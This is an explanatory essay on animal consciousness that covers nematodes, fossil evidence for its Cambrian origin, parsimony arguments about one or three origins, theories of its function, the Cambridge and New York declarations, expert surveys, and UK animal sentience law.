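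The next possible boundary for consciousness is having nerve cells, which would include corals, anemones and jellyfish. Nerve cells let distant parts of a body affect each other quickly, and Bielecki suggests in Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* that learning may be integral to them. But the spinal cord has a great many nerve cells and shows no sign of feeling anything by itself. If this boundary is too wide, we might restrict reef restoration or jellyfish fisheries needlessly, but if it is right and we ignore it, we overlook a whole branch of conscious animals.

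A brain combines signals from the whole body so that the animal does one thing at a time. That fits how human experience seems to form a single whole. But it is hard to say what counts as a brain. Zalucki and colleagues apply the word to the worm's 180 cells because they form a central, connected group that controls behaviour. Having many nerve cells in the head isn't enough for consciousness. The human cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's nerve cells, yet people who lose it or are born without it remain conscious.

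The narrowest boundary would limit consciousness to animals whose brains have certain functions. The human evidence supports this boundary best, since much of what our own brains do is unconscious, but it is hard to choose the functions. Irwin (2020), in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness*, notes that one of Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria is a series of relays between the senses and movement. The worm has relays and two-way connections but far fewer nerve cells than Feinberg and Mallatt require, and nobody knows whether it has selective attention. Becerra and colleagues criticize the criteria for lacking a clear quantitative test.

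Being wrong about whether nematodes can suffer could matter enormously because there are so many of them. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 440 billion billion live in the top layer of the world's soil, making up roughly four-fifths of all animals on land. If they can suffer, our effects on them through farming and every other use of land are far larger than our effects on other animals. If they can't, trying to protect them would waste effort that could help animals with a much stronger claim to protection. The evidence suggests that nematodes probably don't suffer, but it is too thin to rule out that they do. Birch lists them among his priorities for further investigation, and the downside of investigating is far smaller than that of either mistake.

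## Fossils and the family tree: how old consciousness is and how often it arose

Consciousness leaves no fossils, so researchers can only date it indirectly. They decide which living groups of animals are probably conscious and work out when those groups last shared an ancestor. Then they look for fossils with the kinds of brain or sense organ that seem to matter for consciousness in the living animals. Both steps depend on being right about the living animals. If insects and crabs feel nothing, for example, fossils of their ancient relatives can't help to date consciousness.

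The method can give both a minimum and a maximum age for vertebrate consciousness. Lampreys and humans last shared an ancestor about 525 to 495 million years ago. If both inherited consciousness from that ancestor, vertebrate consciousness is at least that old. The closest living relatives of vertebrates are sea squirts, which spend their adult lives fixed in one place, filtering water. If the ancestors of sea squirts were never conscious, consciousness arose in our line after the two lines split. But if sea squirts' ancestors had consciousness and later lost it, the split doesn't give a maximum age.

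### Cambrian brains and eyes

The most popular date for the origin of consciousness is the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago, when most of the major animal groups first appear as fossils. The idea is that consciousness began then, or shortly before, in active animals with good eyes and fairly complex brains. Feinberg and Mallatt put its first appearance between 560 and 520 million years ago. These fossils bear on the question:

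| Fossil | Approximate age (millions of years) | Animal | What the fossils preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimberella* | 555 | Slug-like animal | Body, with scratches nearby that suggest it scraped microbes off the sea floor |
| *Cardiodictyon* | 525 | Worm-like relative of arthropods, with legs | Traces of a brain |
| *Haikouichthys* | 518 | Small jawless fish | Eyes and parts of a skull |
| *Fuxianhuia* | 518 | Early arthropod | Dark stains in the head, possibly a brain |
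| *Anomalocaris* | 515 | Large predator related to arthropods | Eyes with at least 16,000 lenses each |
| *Plectronoceras* | 490 | Early cephalopod | Shell only |

The University of Arizona's *525-million-year-old fossil defies textbook explanation for brain evolution* describes how Nicholas Strausfeld, Frank Hirth and their colleagues compared the brain of *Cardiodictyon* with those of other fossils and of living arthropods, including spiders and centipedes. The *Cardiodictyon* brain had three parts, each linked to its own pair of head appendages. The team also compared where particular genes are active in living species, and concluded that brains have kept the same basic layout since the Cambrian.

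Fossil brains are hard to interpret. In 2018 Jianni Liu and colleagues argued that the stains in *Fuxianhuia* could be films of microbes that grew as the animals decayed. Cambrian vertebrates are a bigger problem, because the oldest well-preserved vertebrate brain described by 2023 came from a fish about 319 million years old. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that the brain structures needed for open-ended learning first appeared in both vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian. Their conclusion about vertebrates rests mainly on comparisons between living species.

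Fossil eyes are better evidence of what an animal could do. An animal with thousands of lenses presumably had enough nerve cells to use the images they formed. But box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and no central brain, so good eyes are weak evidence of a complex brain and even weaker evidence of experience.

The lack of older fossil brains doesn't rule out an earlier origin, because soft tissue rarely survives.

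### Why the dates for cephalopods differ

Feinberg and Mallatt include cephalopods among the animals that became conscious in or around the Cambrian. Jablonka and Ginsburg think cephalopods became conscious around 250 million years later. The dates differ mostly because Feinberg and Mallatt start with the first cephalopods, while Jablonka and Ginsburg start with the coleoids, the group that contains octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

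The evidence for the earlier date is weak. Feinberg and Mallatt reason that early cephalopods had bodies and senses like those of their modern relatives, so they must have been active animals that could find their way around and form mental images. But the early cephalopod *Plectronoceras* left only a small curved shell, and at about 490 million years old it is too young for the range of 560 to 520 million years. Some researchers have reported older cephalopod fossils, but these are disputed.

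Nearly all the evidence of consciousness in living cephalopods also comes from coleoids. Nautiluses, which kept the external shell, have eyes without lenses and met only one of the eight criteria for pain in the UK review. If their ancestors were never conscious, consciousness in cephalopods began after the coleoid line split from theirs, which probably happened around 400 million years ago. If nautiluses and octopuses inherited consciousness from a common ancestor, it is older than that split. Hardly anyone has studied nautiluses, so both possibilities are open.

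Jablonka and Ginsburg's later date is more reasonable, although 250 million years may be too long a gap. Coleoid fossils from Montana date from more than 320 million years ago, roughly 165 to 220 million years after the Cambrian. If pressure from predatory fish drove the evolution of consciousness in the ancestors of octopuses, as Jablonka and Ginsburg think, vertebrates had probably been conscious for well over 100 million years by then.

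### One origin or three

Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are only distantly related. In the simplified tree below, capitals mark these three groups, which have the best evidence of consciousness. The capitals don't reflect differences within each group.

```
Common ancestor
├── Deuterostomes
│   ├── starfish and acorn worms
│   └── chordates
│       ├── lancelets
│       └── sea squirts + VERTEBRATES
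└── Protostomes
    ├── roundworms + ARTHROPODS
    └── Spiralia
        ├── flatworms
        └── others
            ├── segmented worms
            └── snails and clams + CEPHALOPODS
```

*Lancelets are small, fish-like animals without a backbone. A plus sign joins two groups that are each other's closest relatives on this tree.*

Suppose the seven groups in lower case are not conscious. If consciousness arose separately in each of the other three groups, there were three changes, all gains. If it arose once, in the common ancestor, each of the seven groups must have lost it separately, so there were eight changes, one gain and seven losses.

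Biologists often prefer the history with the fewest changes, which here is three origins. But this method weighs gains and losses equally, and complex abilities are usually easier to lose than to gain. If each loss counts as 1 point and each gain as *g* points, three origins total 3*g*, and a single origin followed by seven losses totals *g* + 7. The totals are equal when *g* is 3.5, so a single origin is the better explanation only if gaining consciousness is more than 3.5 times as hard as losing it.

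The threshold depends on which animals the tree includes and how it groups them. If we added velvet worms, which are close relatives of arthropods, and assumed they weren't conscious, there would be an eighth loss and the threshold would rise to 4. If flatworms and segmented worms formed a single branch, they could have lost consciousness together, and the threshold would fall to 3.

Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that animals lost consciousness when they lost their brains or their brains became much simpler. That could explain the losses in starfish, which have no brain, clams, which have no head, and sea squirts, which lose most of their simple brain when they settle down as adults. It is harder to explain why snails or segmented worms, which still have brains and move around in search of food, would have lost an ability that helped their ancestors.

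The count also assumes that the seven groups aren't conscious, when in most cases researchers have hardly tested them. The result changes if we treat some groups as unknown and let them be conscious wherever this makes the history simpler:

| Groups we assume are not conscious | Separate origins | Single early origin | How much harder a gain must be for a single origin to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3 gains | 1 gain, 7 losses | More than 3.5 times |
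| Only starfish and acorn worms, lancelets, and sea squirts | 2 gains | 1 gain, 3 losses | More than 3 times |
| None | Not needed | 1 gain | A single origin wins at any ratio |

In the second row, consciousness arose once in vertebrates and once in the ancestor of all protostomes, so bees, octopuses and roundworms would have inherited it from that ancestor. In the last row, the common ancestor was conscious and none of its descendants lost the ability. Evidence that snails, segmented worms and roundworms are conscious would therefore suggest that consciousness arose much earlier in protostomes.

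Feinberg and Mallatt favour the view that consciousness arose three separate times. They think many animals never evolved it because it uses a lot of energy. Clams, for example, get by with tiny brains and protective shells.

Jablonka and Ginsburg think there were two or three origins. They count two if vertebrates and arthropods inherited open-ended learning from a common ancestor and cephalopods evolved it separately. But that ancestor was also an ancestor of cephalopods, so the line leading to cephalopods would have had to lose the ability and later regain it. On the tree above, the two-origin account takes two gains and at least five losses, and it is never the most parsimonious history, whatever the value of *g*. It also conflicts with a Cambrian origin, since molecular clocks place the common ancestor of vertebrates and arthropods before the Cambrian.

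Three origins is the best explanation if the groups in between lack consciousness. But the evidence that they lack it is poor, so our confidence in three origins should be modest.

### The nervous system of the common ancestor

If the common ancestor of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods had no brain, a single origin of consciousness would be hard to reconcile with any theory that ties consciousness to brains. Feinberg and Mallatt say it had none, and that brains in the three groups evolved separately. The zoologist Sebastian Shimeld disagrees in The Scientist's *What was the first animal to evolve a brain*. He thinks the first brain-like cluster of nerve cells probably evolved about 600 million years ago at the front end of a worm-like animal, and that later brains descend from it. Comb jellies, which are not bilaterians, may have evolved a centralised nervous system independently,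 according to the University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain*.

Similar genes shape the brains of very different animals, which is evidence of a shared origin, but genes can be older than the organs they now help build. In a vertebrate embryo, three clusters of cells send out signals that help shape the brain. Scientific American's *Worm Discovery Illuminates How Our Brains Might Have Evolved* describes similar signals in acorn worms, which have nothing like a vertebrate brain and whose ancestors split from ours probably more than 500 million years ago. The common ancestor might have used these signals for something else, or it might have had a more complex brain that acorn worms later lost.

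Acoels, a group of small marine worms, could help to settle what the ancestor was like. According to Hulett, Potter and Srivastava (2020), in *Neural architecture and regeneration in the acoel Hofstenia miamia*, the wider group that includes acoels probably branched off before all other bilaterians separated from one another. The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026) covers new work on *Hofstenia miamia*.

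Chandra, Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed neural computation and the evolution of the first brains*, found that the worm's brain is a ring of nerve tissue under the skin of the head. It is much denser than the nerve net of a jellyfish, with hundreds of nerve fibres in each bundle instead of two or three. But they found almost no specialised regions. The layout also differed from worm to worm, and the number of sensory patches in the brain varied about tenfold among worms of the same age and size.

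To find out whether different parts of the brain do different jobs, the researchers cut pieces off the worms. Hungry worms normally move towards a block of jelly containing tiny prey. Two days after the operation, before the missing tissue had grown back, worms that had lost the right half or the top half of the head did this as well as intact worms. Worms missing about 80% of the brain still found the prey when it was plentiful, but not when it was scarce. Tails without heads couldn't move around.

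The researchers also split the heads of other worms into pieces that stayed attached to the body. Worms whose heads were split into two or four pieces still found food, but those with six pieces did not, although they still moved in a coordinated way. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the brain consists of many similar units, or "tiles", that can each do most of what the worm needs but work better together. They propose that early brains formed when a nerve net became concentrated in the head, and that specialised regions evolved later.

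A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, found the anatomical evidence compelling but wanted more direct proof that the tiles work alike. A larger uncertainty is where acoels belong on the tree. Some genetic analyses place them with starfish and acorn worms, in which case their brain might have been simplified from a more complex one. Even if acoels branched off first, they have been evolving for as long as we have, so their brain may have changed a great deal.

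If the common ancestor had a brain like this, Feinberg and Mallatt would say it was not conscious, because they think consciousness requires detailed sensory maps and this brain has no regions to hold them. Theories that focus on what a brain does give a less definite answer. The panther worm combines information about hunger and prey to decide whether to hunt. It can also pursue a live shrimp, but it lags 20 to 30 seconds behind, so it might just be following a trail of scent. The work makes it more plausible that the common ancestor had a brain, but does little to support the idea that the ancestor was conscious.

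### What consciousness evolved to do

Another way to date consciousness is to ask what it was first useful for, and when animals first needed that. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, warn that a trait's present use may not be its original one. Dinosaurs, for example, had feathers before any of them could fly. Consciousness might now help us plan or understand other people, but have first been useful for something else.

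Fitch and colleagues group the proposed functions of consciousness by time. Consciousness might help an animal to learn for the future, to choose whether to respond to hunger, thirst or danger in the present, or to combine recent events into one coherent experience. These could all be correct. Fitch and colleagues also discuss Irina Mikhalevich's suggestion that one kind of experience could be useful and another a by-product. For example, natural selection might have favoured feelings of pleasure and pain while visual experience arose as a side effect, or the reverse.

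Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness solved a navigation problem. A simple worm can follow a smell, but if it loses the trail, it has to search without a target. An animal with a mental map can keep going without a trail. But as Key and colleagues objected, having a mental map doesn't imply having experience.

In 2013 Michael Trestman argued that minds became important in animals with "complex active bodies", meaning bodies with jointed or flexible limbs, senses that work at a distance, and the ability to move fast and handle objects. To control such a body, an animal has to choose among many possible movements and allow for how its own movement changes what it sees.

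Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages. They found complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. These three independently evolved a combination of traits that let them move quickly in three dimensions and act in advance instead of just reacting. Coombs and Trestman emphasize sharp eyes and layered visual areas in the brain, which greatly increased the amount of information to process.

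The survey supports three separate origins of complex cognition, but complex cognition may not be the same thing as consciousness. Because the three lineages share so many traits, it is also hard to tell which of those traits mattered. People also control their complicated bodies largely without awareness, as Descartes noted about walking.

Trestman's account implies that arthropods became conscious in the Cambrian. The first fish could see and swim, but they had no jaws and nothing to grasp with, so on a strict version of the account vertebrates would have become conscious later, perhaps when jaws evolved.

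Jablonka and Ginsburg think consciousness evolved along with unlimited associative learning, an open-ended form of learning. Animals that learned this way could catch more prey, escape more predators and choose better mates, which put pressure on every species around them. They suggest that this helped cause the rapid evolution of the Cambrian. In 2025 Russell Bicknell and colleagues reported that the shells of a small Australian animal, *Lapworthella*, became thicker about 517 million years ago as punctured shells became more common. This is some direct evidence of an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey, but it doesn't show that either learned in an open-ended way.

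Jablonka and Ginsburg also explain why a feeling could be more useful than the bodily state it tracks. An antelope at a water hole feels relief from thirst many minutes before its salt balance recovers, so it can stop drinking and leave before a predator arrives. Leaving early would help the antelope whether or not the signal that ends its drinking is conscious.

Jablonka and Ginsburg think excessive suffering was greatest in the first conscious animals, because animals that learned to react to partial signs of danger would often have reacted to harmless things. If so, the first conscious animals may have been unusually anxious. On this account, which is speculative, later animals evolved ways of forgetting that reduced the suffering but didn't end it.

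Andrews and Miller, in *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, propose that consciousness first helped animals coordinate with each other. Before the Cambrian, many animals lived in groups but moved slowly or not at all, so staying together was easy. Once animals had muscles, memories and a choice of actions, their neighbours became unpredictable and groups risked breaking up. An animal that felt bad away from the group and good near it would have paid attention to its neighbours and learned to predict them.

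Andrews and Miller support this with evidence that many living species choose company over basic physical needs, and that brain areas involved in social behaviour and in feelings are closely connected. They acknowledge that consciousness has other uses today, so a solitary animal could still be conscious. But social needs may be strong in living animals because their ancestors were social for a long time, whether or not consciousness began with social life.

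They also suggest that trilobites, which had legs and eyes, might have stayed together by simpler means, following chemicals or touching each other, much as ants follow scent trails. If that was enough for trilobites, it is unclear why other Cambrian animals needed feelings to stay together.

Andrews and Miller's account also has a tension over dates. It starts about 530 million years ago, but one of their arguments presumes that consciousness is widespread among living animals, and they cite Andrews's case that all animals are conscious. If jellyfish and sponges inherited consciousness from an ancestor they share with us, it began long before the Cambrian. Andrews and Miller partly avoid the problem by saying only when feeling became socially useful, not when it first occurred. In that case, their social account might explain why consciousness spread or persisted, but not why it first appeared.

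| Account | What consciousness was first useful for | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Finding the way without a trail to follow | 560–520 million years ago |
| Trestman | Controlling a complex active body | Cambrian for arthropods, possibly later for vertebrates and cephalopods |
| Jablonka and Ginsburg | Open-ended learning | 540–485 million years ago for vertebrates and arthropods, about 250 million years later for coleoids |
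| Andrews and Miller | Staying with the group | About 530 million years ago |
| Humphrey | Making experiences matter to the individual | Less than about 315 million years ago, in warm-blooded mammals and birds |

*Trestman's account concerns embodied minds in general, so the dates in that row are what it would imply if consciousness arose with them.*

Four of the five accounts date consciousness in at least some animals to the Cambrian, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Eyes, fast movement, predators and larger brains all became common at about the same time, so almost any proposal based on one of them will give a similar date. Humphrey's date differs because he ties consciousness to warm blood, which evolved much later. To choose between the others, researchers would need animals that have one of these traits without the rest, such as a fast-moving animal that learns poorly,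 and a reliable way to tell whether those animals are conscious.

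## Expert judgement and the choice of a starting assumption

No experiment, brain comparison or fossil has settled which animals are conscious. People still have to decide how to treat animals and which ones to study, and many rely on what experts think. Groups of scholars have twice issued public declarations on the subject.

### The Cambridge and New York declarations

The neuroscientist Philip Low wrote *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012) and edited it with five colleagues. Participants at a conference in memory of Francis Crick signed it in one evening. They declared that lacking a neocortex, the six-layered cortex found only in mammals, "does not appear to preclude an organism from experiencing affective states", such as fear or pleasure.

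The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012) states that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures including octopuses, have the "neurological substrates that generate consciousness". To conclude from this that these animals are conscious, we would need to know which brain structures generate consciousness, and researchers still disagree about that. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the subject for a grant-maker, noted in 2017 that several signatories had since written papers that left open the possibility that consciousness requires a cortex.

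*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2024) made no claims about particular brain structures. In a post on her website, *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews explains that the three organisers worked out the wording with 39 scholars and chose a declaration because a review paper would have reflected only its authors' views.

| | Cambridge, 2012 | New York, 2024 |
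|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Conference participants, perhaps 15 | 40 at the launch, nearly 600 by November 2026 |
| Main claim | Many animals have the brain structures that generate consciousness | Strong scientific support for consciousness in some groups, and at least a realistic possibility in others |
| Animals named | All mammals and birds, and octopuses | Mammals and birds (strong support); all other vertebrates, cephalopods, decapods and insects (realistic possibility) |
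| Treatment of animals | Nothing | Ignoring a realistic possibility of consciousness is irresponsible |

Strong scientific support means that the evidence clearly favours consciousness, which is a much stronger claim than a realistic possibility. Someone who thought bees had a 15% chance of being conscious could sincerely call that a realistic possibility, but couldn't claim strong support. Georgia Mason was therefore not being inconsistent when she signed the New York Declaration, although she and Michelle Lavery had argued that the usual evidence of pain in fish could come from animals that feel nothing.

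Fenton (2024), in *The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, reads the declaration as a scale of likelihood. The organisers attached no numbers to the scale, so signatories may disagree about how likely consciousness is in any given group of animals.

### Lau's objection

In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objected that claiming "strong scientific support" for consciousness is an overstatement even for mammals and birds. Researchers find phenomenal consciousness hard to study even in people. For example, someone who glimpses a number plate may be unable to recall every character, but can accurately report some of them if a cue directs her to just those. Some researchers infer that she experienced the whole plate, but others dispute this.

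The declaration's organisers relied on evidence of learning, memory, problem-solving and self-awareness. Lau replies that people with blindsight can learn to react to threats they report not seeing, so flexible behaviour can occur without experience. He would like to believe that mammals and birds are conscious, but thinks that announcing a consensus too early could discourage work on better tests. He also worries that the public will hear that experts have declared insects conscious. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* justifies this worry, because its headline goes well beyond the declaration the experts signed.

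Lau is right that none of this evidence is conclusive, but it can still be strong. Some of the best evidence for mammals, such as the blindsight experiments on monkeys, is also more specific than flexible behaviour. His objection is more persuasive for birds, because the closest equivalent to the monkey experiments is an experiment on two crows.

Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, presents a more general objection through an imaginary sceptic. The sceptic says that a scientific explanation may only appeal to causes that we already know exist and can produce the effect. Conscious experiences don't qualify, because some philosophers deny that they exist in the ordinary sense, and others, like Huxley, deny that they affect behaviour. A moderate character answers that we know from our own lives that experiences exist and affect what we do. For example, he went back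 to the Musée d'Orsay because he had enjoyed his last visit. The sceptic replies that scientists were right to ban this kind of first-person evidence, because it held psychology back. The moderate's answer is better, because the ban would also prevent scientists from saying that people are conscious.

Other critics think the declaration leaves open how much harm we are willing to do to animals to prove that we shouldn't harm them, a question raised in the Kimmela Center's *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. Andrews has to face this question because she hopes laboratories will study consciousness in the flies and worms they already keep.

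### What surveys have found

A list of signatures doesn't show how many experts disagree, because those who disagree don't sign. Surveys can give some idea. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers for *Animal emotions and consciousness*, recruiting them through university departments and Twitter. Nearly half were graduate students.

| Group | Emotions in most or all members | Consciousness in most or all members | Average confidence (1–5) |
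|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 92% | 4.5 |
| Other mammals | 89% | 73% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 61% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 64% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 53% | At least 39% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | At least 39% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 20–25% | 2.5 |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 20–25% | 2.4 |

*The percentages are the shares of respondents who gave each answer.*

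The survey may overstate support among researchers generally, since people interested in animal minds were more likely to respond. But Zipple and colleagues defined consciousness as self-awareness, which is more demanding than minimal consciousness, so the figures may understate how many researchers think these animals have experiences.

Respondents who were unsure about a group tended to answer that it lacked consciousness. One who denied consciousness to every non-human animal explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." But denying consciousness to them all is also a guess, and a much stronger claim than "I don't know".

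Zipple and colleagues also found what they call a bias. In the questions about emotion, 68% of respondents said that an animal's closeness to humans had influenced their answers, although 81% said closeness wasn't necessary for emotion. These answers are compatible, because closeness to humans could be evidence of emotion without being necessary for it. More surprisingly, respondents attributed consciousness to octopuses and their relatives slightly more often than to birds, though only 2% of respondents studied octopuses or their relatives. Zipple and colleagues wonder whether popular books and films such as *My Octopus Teacher* had an effect.

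A survey of philosophers in 2020 asked for which groups some members are conscious. About 1,090 people answered this question.

| Group | Accepted or leaned towards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Newborn babies | 84% | 5% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |

The survey came before most of the bumblebee experiments, and opinion about insects may have changed since. Only 23% of the philosophers invited to take the whole survey completed it.

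Neither survey asked for probabilities. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* for Coefficient Giving reached no strong conclusions about which animals are conscious, though he judged some more likely to be conscious than others. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (Sebo, 2026) suggests a 90% probability of consciousness for mammals, 80% for birds, 70% for other vertebrates, 60% for cephalopods and decapods, and 50% for other invertebrates. Sebo offers these figures as an example of a simple rule people could follow, and did not calculate them from evidence. Taken literally, they would give a clam or a nematode an even chance of being conscious, which is much higher than the evidence supports.

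### What expert opinion is evidence for

Expert opinion is most reliable when experts can learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, but no one has been able to check a judgement about whether bees are conscious. The experts are also largely judging the same experiments, and some signatories carried them out, so 600 signatures are far from 600 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who has already weighed the experiments carefully learns little more about bees from the experts' agreement.

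The signatures are better evidence that insect consciousness is a realistic possibility than that insects are conscious. If hundreds of people who know the research well take a possibility seriously, it is hard to argue that the evidence lets us dismiss it.

### Andrews's trilemma

Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, summarises her 2024 argument that the marker method can't tell us which animals are conscious. The method can increase our confidence that even the nematode *C. elegans* is conscious, although many people presume that it isn't. She thinks this leaves us with three options:

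- accept that the worms are conscious
- reject the particular markers that the worms have
- stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

Andrews chooses to stop using markers for this purpose. She thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness before we can say which animals are conscious, and that researchers will reach one faster if they accept the hypothesis that all animals are conscious. They could then study how each animal is conscious instead of whether it is.

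According to Closer To Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains*, the precedent Andrews has in mind is the work of Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who helped make consciousness a scientific subject by supposing, without waiting for proof, that "higher mammals" have some of its essential features. In an article from York University, Andrews also argues that worms or flies, if conscious, could be especially useful to study because they lack complications such as language.

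The trilemma is weaker than it looks, because the marker method produces probabilities. If markers raised the chance that a worm is conscious from 1% to 5%, the method would be working properly, and nobody would have to accept that worms are conscious. Researchers can also make a marker stricter without abandoning the method, as Brown and Birch did for motivational trade-offs.

Presuming that all animals are conscious could also distort the theory that Andrews wants. Suppose worms feel nothing, but researchers presume they do and treat a worm's responses to hunger and injury as data about experience. A theory that fits those data would have to allow consciousness in an animal with 302 neurons. The researchers might then cite the theory as evidence that worms are conscious, though they had assumed it from the start. Crick and Koch took a much smaller risk with other mammals, whose brains are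 like ours.

Andrews could answer that researchers can look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour within a single species, which she encourages them to do. She also accepts that further study might show some species aren't conscious. But without a secure theory of consciousness, it's unclear which results would show this.

Her proposal is more convincing as advice about what to study. A researcher who presumes that sea anemones feel nothing has little reason to test them, and the lack of tests can then be mistaken for evidence that they aren't conscious.

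### Other starting assumptions

Scientists have traditionally presumed that an animal lacks consciousness until evidence shows otherwise. People easily see minds where there are none, even in moving triangles in a cartoon, and this presumption guards against that mistake. But a lack of proof is only weak evidence that an animal isn't conscious.

*Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* (Dacey, 2018) contrasts two replacements for this presumption. Irina Mikhalevich, Russell Powell and Corina Logan would keep a default hypothesis but choose it case by case. Dacey would have no default, a view he calls evidentialism. *Evidence in Default* (Dacey, 2023) argues that defaults distort how researchers evaluate evidence, by leading them to ask whether to reject the default instead of how well the evidence supports each hypothesis.

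For example, suppose we start with a 10% chance that an animal is conscious, and four independent experiments each double the odds. Any one of them alone would raise the chance only to 18%, too little to rule out an unconscious explanation. All four together would raise it to 64%.

Evidentialism is the best guide to what we should believe, but it doesn't supply the starting probability. For animals that seem relevantly similar to ones we know are conscious, Sebo suggests starting with a middling figure or a range such as 10–90%. In the example above, the four experiments would raise that range to 64–99%. Using a range shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting point.

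### What to believe and what to do

People insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire is likely, because a fire would do so much damage. Similarly, the suffering we could cause by wrongly assuming that crabs don't feel pain may be a reason to protect them, but it isn't evidence that they feel pain.

Birch's moderate character says scientists should weigh the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing an important truth. This is a good reason to study consciousness in neglected animals and to consider first-person evidence, but it shouldn't affect how likely we think a particular animal is to be conscious.

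Sebo distinguishes between the assumption best supported by evidence, the one most useful for research, and those meant to guide how we treat animals. Andrews's presumption could be useful for research even if it is false. But Sebo warns that people who explore a working hypothesis may start to find it more plausible than the evidence justifies.

In 2020, Mikhalevich and Powell argued that the standards of evidence and risk that justify protecting vertebrates also support protecting some invertebrates. Sebo describes two ways to account for the risk of error. A precautionary approach compares how bad each mistake would be and avoids the worse one. An expected-weight approach also considers how likely each mistake is. Under the second approach, if ants have a 10% chance of being conscious and could suffer 10% as much as humans, an ant's worst pain would count for 1% as much as the worst human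 pain.

On those invented figures, 100 ants in the worst pain would matter as much as one person in the worst pain. There are roughly 2.5 million ants for every human, so even a small probability that ants are conscious could have enormous consequences. This makes the expected-weight approach very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) proposes a precautionary framework that doesn't depend on precise probabilities. Scientists need only agree that there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, an agreement Birch calls a "meta-consensus". Members of the public would then help decide which precautions are proportionate.

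West (2026) objects in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* that this still leaves scientists making important moral judgements without being accountable to the public. For example, deciding which possibilities are serious enough to act on is partly a moral question. West would replace the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert opinions that makes their value judgements explicit. This would improve on collecting signatures because it would also record disagreement. But it would not make the experts better at judging whether a crab is conscious, since they would still have no way to check their answers.

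### Crabs, octopuses and UK law

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods as sentient. Parliament added the invertebrates after the 2021 review of the evidence. The Act created the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether government policy takes proper account of these animals' welfare. The Act doesn't directly ban any way of treating them.

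Other laws still define "animal" differently. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against causing unnecessary suffering, covers neither cephalopods nor decapods. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses, squid and cuttlefish but not crabs or lobsters. The 2015 slaughter rules cover crabs and lobsters. The committee pointed out these inconsistencies in January 2026.

Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces an open letter that 126 academics and professionals sent to ministers on 26 November 2026. They asked the government to make the other laws consistent with the 2022 Act and to create a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of other groups of animals. Ministers can already add animals to the Act, but nothing determines when they should consider doing so.

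The signatories were particularly concerned about insects, including those farmed for food and livestock feed. Adult bees, wasps and ants now meet as many of the criteria for pain as true crabs did in the 2021 review. This is a good argument for reviewing insects, but evidence about adult bees may not apply to farmed insects, which are mostly flies and beetles, often larvae.

The letter cites the New York Declaration as stating a realistic possibility of "sentience" in insects, but the declaration refers to "conscious experience", which need not feel good or bad. The case for welfare protection depends mainly on whether an animal's experiences do feel good or bad. Ministers who set up a review process would have to decide whether it should assess sentience or any conscious experience, and whether a realistic possibility is enough to protect a group or only enough to start a review.
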